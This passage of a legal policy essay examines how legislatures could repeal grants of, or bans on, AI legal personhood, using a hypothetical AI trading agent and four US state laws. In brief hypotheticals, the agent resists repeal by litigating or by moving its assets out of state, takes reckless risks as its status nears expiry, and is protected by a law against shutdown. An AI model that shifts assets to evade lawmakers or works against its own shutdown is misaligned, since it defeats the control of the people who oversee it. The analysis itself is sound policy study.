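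Bayern accepts that legislatures could repeal the statutes behind the scheme. But American courts generally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal affairs, so the scheme would need only one permissive state. Bayern (2019) concluded on an Oxford University law blog that only "a fundamental overhaul of business law" could prevent such companies. That may be too strong, since Congress could require every company to have a human with real power to overrule its software. But the rule would be difficult to enforce because operating agreements are usually private and a founder could give the state the name of a false member.

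The state could still dissolve a particular company once it found out who or what was running it. Legal systems routinely dissolve companies, which is the best evidence that withdrawing legal personhood can be an ordinary procedure. Bayern explains that a dissolved company continues to exist while it winds up, which can take years. During that time it sells its assets and can still sue and be sued.

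Repealing a statute on AI personhood would go further than dissolving a company, because it would end a whole class of legal persons. Dissolution ends only one company, under rules that existed when people dealt with it. An ordinary company also has owners, who receive any money that remains after it is dissolved. Bayern imagines a robot whose company buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbors discover that the robot controls the company and ask a court to dissolve it. It is unclear who should get the house. If the seller took it back and kept the $350,000, the seller would make a large profit for no good reason.

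### Repealing a trading agent's status

No court has decided a case like the following example, so its answers about property and debts are inferences from general legal principles.

Suppose a US state passes a statute that lets an AI trading agent own property, make contracts and be sued. The agent has $10 million in assets and owes $6 million when the legislature repeals the statute. The repeal takes effect the next day and doesn't mention the agent's property or debts.

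The creditors no longer have anyone to sue. Their contracts were with the agent, and a court might refuse to make its developer pay, just as the House of Lords refused to make states pay the Tin Council's debts. But the agent's assets still exist, and a court would probably look for a way to appoint someone to sell them and pay the creditors. If the assets sold for their full $10 million, the creditors would get the $6 million they are owed and $4 million would remain. A rushed sale might bring only $5 million, leaving the creditors $1 million short.

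It is less clear who should get any surplus, because the agent has no shareholders. The developer could claim the money because it built the agent, but then it would have a reason to lobby for repeal. The state could claim it as ownerless property, but then the legislature would profit from its own decision to repeal.

The US Constitution also requires governments to pay compensation when they take private property. The agent could argue that this rule protects its $4 million as it would protect a company's. The state would answer that the agent could own property only because of a statute that no longer exists. The creditors have a stronger case, because their own legal personhood doesn't depend on that statute. If the repeal canceled their $6 million in claims, they could argue that the state had taken their property and impaired their contracts.

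The legislature could avoid much of this by copying company law. It could ban new trades immediately but let the agent keep its other legal powers for two years while it sold its assets and paid its debts. This would protect people who had relied on the agent's status, though it would leave open who gets the surplus.

The agent might also resist. It can go to court, and it has $4 million in net assets to spend on lawyers. There is some precedent for letting a legal person defend its own status. Bayern notes that in 1935 New York's highest court held that a company whose legal existence is in dispute keeps enough "life" to "defend its right to exist". The agent could also move its assets into an out-of-state company of the kind Bayern describes while the legislature was still debating. A temporary limit on large transfers would make that harder.

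### An expiry date and a named successor

Suppose the original statute had granted the status for five years. Unless the legislature renewed it, a licensed trust company would take over the agent's assets and debts, pay the creditors from the assets, and give any surplus to a public compensation fund for people harmed by AI systems.

Granting personhood for a fixed, renewable term settles the financial questions before anyone deals with the agent. Lenders know when the status will end and can demand repayment before then. The agent and its creditors have a weaker constitutional objection to losing the status, because the expiry date was always part of the arrangement, like a reservation clause in a charter. Supporters of AI personhood would also have to win a vote to keep the status, instead of opponents having to win one to end it. However, people who make money from the agent will lobby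 for renewal, and legislators may come to treat it as automatic.

An expiry date could also affect the agent's behavior. Salib and Goldstein expect AI systems to obey the law partly because the systems want to keep trading, and that incentive weakens as the date approaches. An agent that expected to lose everything might borrow heavily and take large risks with the money. The statute could guard against this by limiting new debt in the final year and letting the trust company inspect the accounts. The trust company's liability should be capped at the value of the assets it receives, since otherwise no firm would want the job.

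### Path dependence

An expiry date helps less when other laws have come to rely on the status. Novelli and colleagues discuss this problem as path dependence, the tendency of earlier choices to make some later choices easier and others harder. They argue that theories of personhood, the state of AI technology, existing regulation and court precedents shape the debate on AI personhood. For example, scholars tend to discuss a broad bundle of rights when people are optimistic about AI, and only one or two narrow rights in more skeptical periods.

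In Novelli and colleagues' account, the clearest current example of a legal status that is hard to change works against AI personhood. The European Union's AI Act and its revised product liability rules treat AI systems as products. Because these rules are connected, changing AI's status in one law would create conflicts with others.

Repealing a statute that granted AI personhood could leave references to AI persons throughout the law. After ten years, tax laws might have a category for AI taxpayers, and banking rules might cap how much an AI borrower can owe. Judges would have decided cases about AI contracts by analogy with companies, and might then use those decisions in cases about privacy or free speech. A legislature could limit this at the start by stating that the status applies only to listed purposes, and that the word "person" in other statutes does not include AI systems.

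If judges recognize AI systems as legal persons only after long practice, as Novelli and colleagues expect, many people will already rely on those systems when the ruling comes. An appeal court would find such a ruling much harder to undo than the Indian decision about rivers.

### A law against shutting the agent down

Finally, suppose the statute also forbids anyone to shut the trading agent down. Repealing the statute would then affect the agent's existence as well as its property. If the legislature added this protection only to keep customers from losing their trading partner halfway through a deal, the trust company could complete the deals and switch the agent off. If the legislature thought the agent was owed continued existence, repeal would be much harder to justify.

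*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) distinguishes fictional legal persons from legal identity. Fictional persons, such as companies, exist because the law creates them, so courts can dissolve them and legislatures can change their rights. Legal identity is the official recognition of an individual who already exists, usually through birth registration. It gives access to fundamental rights such as life and freedom from slavery, and international law almost never allows a state to revoke it.

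Alexander and colleagues think that fictional personhood would be the wrong status for an AI system that deserved protection for its own sake, because the state could take the protection away. They call this the derogability problem. They also reject the idea that a limited corporate status could later develop into full legal identity. They tentatively favor legal identity for some advanced future systems, though not for the systems of 2025. Their main reason is that the law would become incoherent if people married AI companions or tried to free them while courts still treated them as objects.

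Governments have often withdrawn legal personhood, although Alexander and colleagues say they are not permitted to. Novelli and colleagues note that states have stripped people of every part of their legal personhood. An old punishment called civil death could remove even the right to life. Modern human rights law forbids this, but it was written for humans. If a legislature gave AI systems legal identity by ordinary statute, a later legislature could repeal that statute, even if it called the rights inalienable, unless a constitution or treaty prevented it.

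A legislature might also discover that it had granted personhood by mistake, as in Solum's example of simulated consciousness. On Alexander and colleagues' account, legal identity recognizes a fact about what a being is, so withdrawing it from a system that never had the relevant qualities would correct an error. But a government could misuse the power to withdraw it against a system that did have those qualities, so the standard of proof would need to be high.

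People could still act against a dangerous AI system that had legal identity. Alexander and colleagues say that a manufacturer's recall would not be allowed to violate the system's fundamental rights, but they think pausing the system would respect those rights because it could run again later. Governments might also limit some of these rights to protect humanity. Alexander and colleagues expect this to require wide consultation and probably a treaty signed by most UN member states. That would take far too long in an emergency, so pausing the system would have to be the first response.

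The legislature in the example could take a similar middle course by ending the agent's right to trade and own property but keeping the ban on shutting it down. The agent could then no longer pay for its servers. If they cost $200,000 a year, the $4 million surplus, held in trust, would pay for twenty years, ignoring interest and inflation. After that, someone else would have to pay for them or pause the agent.

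## Repealing a ban on AI personhood

A legislature can repeal a ban on AI personhood with a single sentence, because AI systems that were never legal persons have no debts to pay or property to distribute. Lawmakers in 12 US states have introduced bills against AI personhood since 2022, and four states had enacted one by September 2026, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026).

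### The four state laws

| State | Year | Core of the law | What it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 2022 | AI, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment "shall not be granted personhood" | Names no one in particular, but appears among the rules on who can be a party to a civil lawsuit |
| North Dakota | 2023 | A general definition of "person" that leaves out AI | The meaning of "person" in state statutes |
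| Utah | 2024 | A governmental entity "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI and ten other categories | Courts, agencies, local governments and the legislature |
| Tennessee | 2026 | "Person" does not include AI, algorithms, software, hardware or machines | The meaning of "person" in state statutes |

*Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) describes how Idaho wrote the first of these laws. The original draft denied personhood to "animals" and "inanimate objects", terms that arguably covered human beings and companies. Its sponsor, Tammy Nichols, then added the word "nonhuman" and a sentence protecting existing companies.

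North Dakota's bill began as a ban that would have denied personhood even to corporations, but legislators replaced the ban with a definition. Tennessee's bill originally defined "person", "life" and "natural person". On April 6, 2026, the state Senate removed the definitions of "life" and "natural person" (LegiList), and the bill became law later that month as Public Chapter 781 (FastDemocracy).

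AI Frontiers counts all four laws as bans. Liebman leaves out North Dakota because its law only tells courts how to read the state code, and the same reasoning applies to Tennessee. A definition is easier to get around than a ban. Tennessee could pass a statute giving trading agents a limited status, with its own definition of "person", and leave the 2026 law in place. Someone could also still ask a Tennessee court to recognize an AI system as a legal person under judge-made law. A Utah court cannot do so, because Utah's ban covers the rights and duties of both human individuals and other legal persons, such as companies.

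It is less clear whether Utah's ban rules out giving an AI even one right. During the debate, state senator Michael Kennedy suggested that the legislature could give the Great Salt Lake a right to "be functional" without making it a person. That fits Kurki's Bundle Theory, on which one right is not enough for personhood. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which goes to court on behalf of animals, disagrees. It argues that a pet with money in trust for its care must be a legal person, so the ban would stop anyone enforcing the trust, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *Animal Law Section Newsletter* (2025). If Kennedy is right, Utah could pass something like Kurki's imaginary Robot Welfare Act without first amending the ban, which it would have to do if the Nonhuman Rights Project is right.

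### How AI came to be listed beside rivers

Nichols was mainly worried about land and farming. She told fellow legislators that groups were using personhood to keep natural resources out of use, and that the farm industry had raised the issue of personhood for animals with her. When asked whether anyone was causing such problems in Idaho, she said no but called the bill "proactive". Her examples from elsewhere were a tree in Georgia that owned itself, an orangutan that had moved to Florida as a legal person, and a planned Texas brothel whose robots were to have workers' rights. Liebman found that no judge had ruled on the tree's status, and that an Argentine appeal court had already struck out the ruling that made the orangutan a person.

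Walt Brooks, who sponsored Utah's bill, talked about a river in Brazil, an elephant in New York and dairy cows. KSL's *Utah passes new bill to define personhood amid environmentalist pushback* reports that campaigners for the Great Salt Lake opposed the bill because they thought personhood might help get water to the lake. AI got little attention in these early debates, and Idaho's law is older than ChatGPT.

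Bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri then copied Utah's 11 categories, according to *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, a June 2026 article in The Regulatory Review by Tony Rost, a former technology adviser to the state of Oregon. After voters in Everett, Washington, gave a local river legal rights, a state representative introduced a bill that denied legal status to AI along with weather and astronomical objects.

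The sponsors of Tennessee's bill had AI in mind, citing chatbots on ballots, robot chief executives and deaths linked to AI companions, according to the Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026).

Because Utah's ban is written as a list, repealing it for AI would be simple to draft. A legislator could delete AI from the list and leave the ban in place for rivers and animals.

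### Bills that declare AI non-sentient

Some newer bills address AI consciousness as well as legal status. Ohio's House Bill 469 would declare AI systems "nonsentient" for all purposes of state law and forbid anyone to consider them conscious or self-aware. It would also bar them from marrying, owning property or serving as company directors. Missouri has a similar bill, and Wisconsin's AB 959 would have declared that AI is not conscious and banned AI marriage and other legal rights for AI. In March 2026 Oklahoma's House of Representatives voted 94 to 2 for what Rost calls an AI consciousness bill. None of these bills was among the four laws in force in September.

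Legislators can decide who is a legal person and later change that decision, but they can't determine by vote whether a system is conscious. If Ohio's declaration turned out to be false, its courts would still have to act on it, and a later law against cruelty to AI systems would contradict it. Rost notes that legal definitions of death and intoxication also put scientific findings into law, but those rest on broad agreement among scientists. Scientists have no such agreement about future AI systems, which the bills don't distinguish from the systems of 2026.

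John Ehrett, a lawyer who supports the aim of the Ohio bill, dislikes its wording for another reason. In *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (2026), he argues that passing a law to deny that AI is sentient suggests that it might have been, since nobody passes a law to clarify that hammers are not persons.

### Why legislators want a ban

The most practical argument is that companies should stay liable for what their software does. Oklahoma's sponsor wanted to stop them from shifting "accidents onto the AI". Kalantry (2025), in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, shares this concern, which is similar to the accountability objection from Bryson, Diamantis and Grant. The concern is a good reason not to grant personhood now, but Kalantry prefers a test that AI systems could pass later if they developed interests of their own or if society came to benefit from making them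 persons.

A legislature can also protect victims without deciding whether an AI is a person. California has passed a law that prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI acted autonomously. The Ohio bill, by contrast, would ban AI personhood but protect the parent companies of businesses that use AI, unless there was evidence of intentional wrongdoing.

Several sponsors gave religious reasons. Nichols told Kalantry by email that natural rights are "rooted in human dignity and the Creator—not algorithms". Thaddeus Claggett, who introduced the Ohio bill, believes that only humans bear God's image and that AI systems will "forever and always be non-sentient". A legislator who holds this view has no reason to change it when the technology improves.

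Ehrett worries mainly about judges. Courts extend the law by analogy, and Ehrett sees two existing lines of cases that they could extend to AI. One concerns companies, which have a constitutional right to free speech. When the parents of a teenager who had killed himself sued Character.AI, a chatbot company, its lawyers argued that the First Amendment "protects speech, not just human speakers". The judge was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, but did not rule it out.

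The other line concerns chimpanzees. Their lawyers asked New York courts to free them, arguing that the animals were self-aware, planned ahead and understood other minds. The courts refused, partly because chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties, though one judge on the state's highest court called the question "a deep dilemma of ethics and policy". Ehrett thinks a lawyer could make much the same argument for a large language model, with far more money behind the case.

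A ban like Utah's would block the second route, at least in state courts applying state law, but it would do little about the first. No state statute can take away a right under the US Constitution, so if federal courts decided that the First Amendment protects what chatbots produce, Utah would have to respect that. The Idaho and Utah laws also don't clearly stop software from running a company, as in Bayern's scheme. AI Frontiers points out that the laws don't address whether a non-person can run one.

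### Does a ban close the question permanently?

All four laws are ordinary statutes that a later legislature can repeal by majority vote, so Rost is wrong as a matter of law to write that every such law "closes the question of AI personhood permanently". Utah's law purports to bind the legislature too, but a future legislature could repeal that provision in the same bill that created a status for AI systems. Rost is right that none of the laws has an expiry date or a procedure for scientific review, so they will remain in force until a legislature repeals them.

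It is hard to see who would campaign to repeal a ban on AI personhood. An AI system that never had legal status has no money of its own and cannot sue, unlike the trading agent in the earlier example, which had $4 million to spend on defending its status. AI developers could lobby for repeal, but voters might reasonably suspect them of trying to escape liability. In 2024, legal scholar Linda Halsey urged Idaho to repeal its ban because it conflicts with the personhood of companies operated through AI, but the ban was still in force two years later.

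A change of party control might lead to repeal in Idaho and Utah, where Republicans voted for the bans by a combined 162 to 5 and Democrats voted against them by 34 to 3. But Tennessee's House passed its bill by 93 to 2, so a change of control there would not bring a large group of opponents to power.

Rost also fears that officials will treat the matter as settled. In 1996 Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control from using its funds to promote gun control. Funding for research on gun violence then fell by 96 percent and stayed low for 24 years, even though Congress had not banned the research. Rost admits that the comparison is loose, because the AI laws don't address research funding. Most research on AI consciousness also doesn't depend on the legislatures of Idaho or Utah.

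A ban takes more power from the courts. AI Frontiers notes that the laws change little today because AI systems already had no rights. Their main effect is to stop judges from recognizing any later. Without a ban, even a failed case can be useful. New York's highest court refused to free Happy, the elephant Brooks complained about, but two judges wrote dissents that later courts and legislators can read. In Utah, a judge would have to reject a similar claim without considering its merits.

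Liebman points out that American courts have repeatedly told advocates for animals to take their case to the legislature, but in Idaho and Utah the legislature has now told the courts not to hear it. Judges in other states can still hear such cases. Hawaii's Supreme Court scheduled argument for November 9, 2026 on whether two zoo elephants have a right to liberty, according to the Nonhuman Rights Project. Utah's legislators could learn from a ruling in a case like this, so a few bans do little harm to the development of the law, but the harm grows as more states copy them. If an AI system did turn out to deserve protection, repeal would not remedy any harm done to it in the meantime.

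### The lawsuit against Utah

The Nonhuman Rights Project sued Utah on January 29, 2025. It argued mainly that the legislature had violated the separation of powers in the state constitution. Judges develop the common law case by case, and the group said the ban was an attempt to "mandate legal conclusions" for them, as its lawyer Jake Davis explains in *NhRP argues Utah court must allow H.B. 249 lawsuit to proceed*. The group did not ask the court to declare any animal a person. State of Utah (2025) asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the group lacked standing, meaning a sufficient stake in the dispute, and that the issue was a political question.

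Liebman reports that the trial court dismissed the case on May 8, 2025 on justiciability grounds, meaning it found the dispute unsuitable for a court to decide. The Michigan newsletter in November 2025 and Rost in June 2026 still described the case as pending. The dismissal is the safer account because Liebman cites the court's order by date. An appeal could explain the difference, but Liebman mentions none.

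The dismissal did not settle whether the ban is constitutional. The question might come up again if a claimant had a concrete case that failed only because of the ban, such as a dispute over a pet trust.

### Slavery and married women's property

Governments have granted legal status to people they once denied it, but slowly. Under the common law that American states inherited from England, a married woman generally could not own property, make contracts or sue without her husband. New York passed a major reform in 1848, and other states removed these restrictions over the following decades, often one restriction at a time and by ordinary statute. Slavery lasted for more than two centuries in what became the United States. Some northern states abolished it by legislation or through their courts, but ending it nationwide took a civil war and the Thirteenth Amendment.

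Slaveholders fought to keep what the law treated as their property. Every company that sells AI would have a similar reason to resist if a state lifted its ban so that nobody could own AI systems. Owners would lose little, and might gain, if the change only let the systems hold money and pay damages. This comparison is about how laws change and does not imply that AI systems are owed what enslaved people were owed.

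### Expiry dates, reviews and narrower bans

Rost suggests that Oklahoma could have given its bill a ten-year sunset clause, an expiry date like the one in the trading agent example. The ban would then end unless legislators renewed it, instead of lasting until they repealed it. A sunset on a ban also carries less risk than one on a grant of personhood, since no AI system would lose property or gain a status when the term ended. Courts could consider the question again, and most would probably still say no. Renewal can become a habit, though. Congress renewed expiring surveillance powers in the PATRIOT Act several times before it let some of them lapse in 2020. AI could also change a great deal in the ten years before the ban expired.

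At a minimum, Rost proposes requiring the legislature to review the ban if a body such as the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, finds that the understanding of AI minds has materially changed. The timing of the review would then depend on evidence rather than a fixed schedule. But somebody would have to commission the assessment, and legislators could review the ban and leave it unchanged. The proposal also fits only one of the reasons for personhood. New evidence about consciousness would be very relevant to Solum's example of an AI that claims constitutional rights, but it wouldn't help legislators decide whether a trading agent should be able to pay its own damages.

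The third model is the United Kingdom's standing committee on animal sentience. The 2022 Act that created it names the animals it covers but lets ministers add other invertebrates without a new Act, so Rost is only partly right to present the committee as an alternative to legislating which species qualify. The committee reports on whether ministers have properly considered animal welfare when making policy, and ministers must respond in Parliament. A similar committee on AI would keep politicians' attention on the subject between crises, but it could not lift a ban unless the statute also gave someone the power to exempt particular kinds of system.

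AI Frontiers also proposes that researchers and policymakers test limited forms of AI status on a small scale. A ban like Utah's hinders such tests because a state agency or city could not grant even a temporary status. The ban therefore keeps people from gathering some of the evidence that might justify repealing it.

AI Frontiers' other suggestion is to ban only the rights that worry people. A state could refuse to recognize marriages between humans and AI systems, including marriages from elsewhere. It could also forbid AI systems to vote, so that a company could not win an election by copying one system a million times. Such laws would leave room for a status designed to make AI systems pay for harm, and legislators could repeal one law without reopening the rest. They would not satisfy Ehrett, since judges could still extend other rights by analogy. AI Frontiers also mentions banning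 AI access to bank accounts, but an AI system would need to hold money to pay damages.
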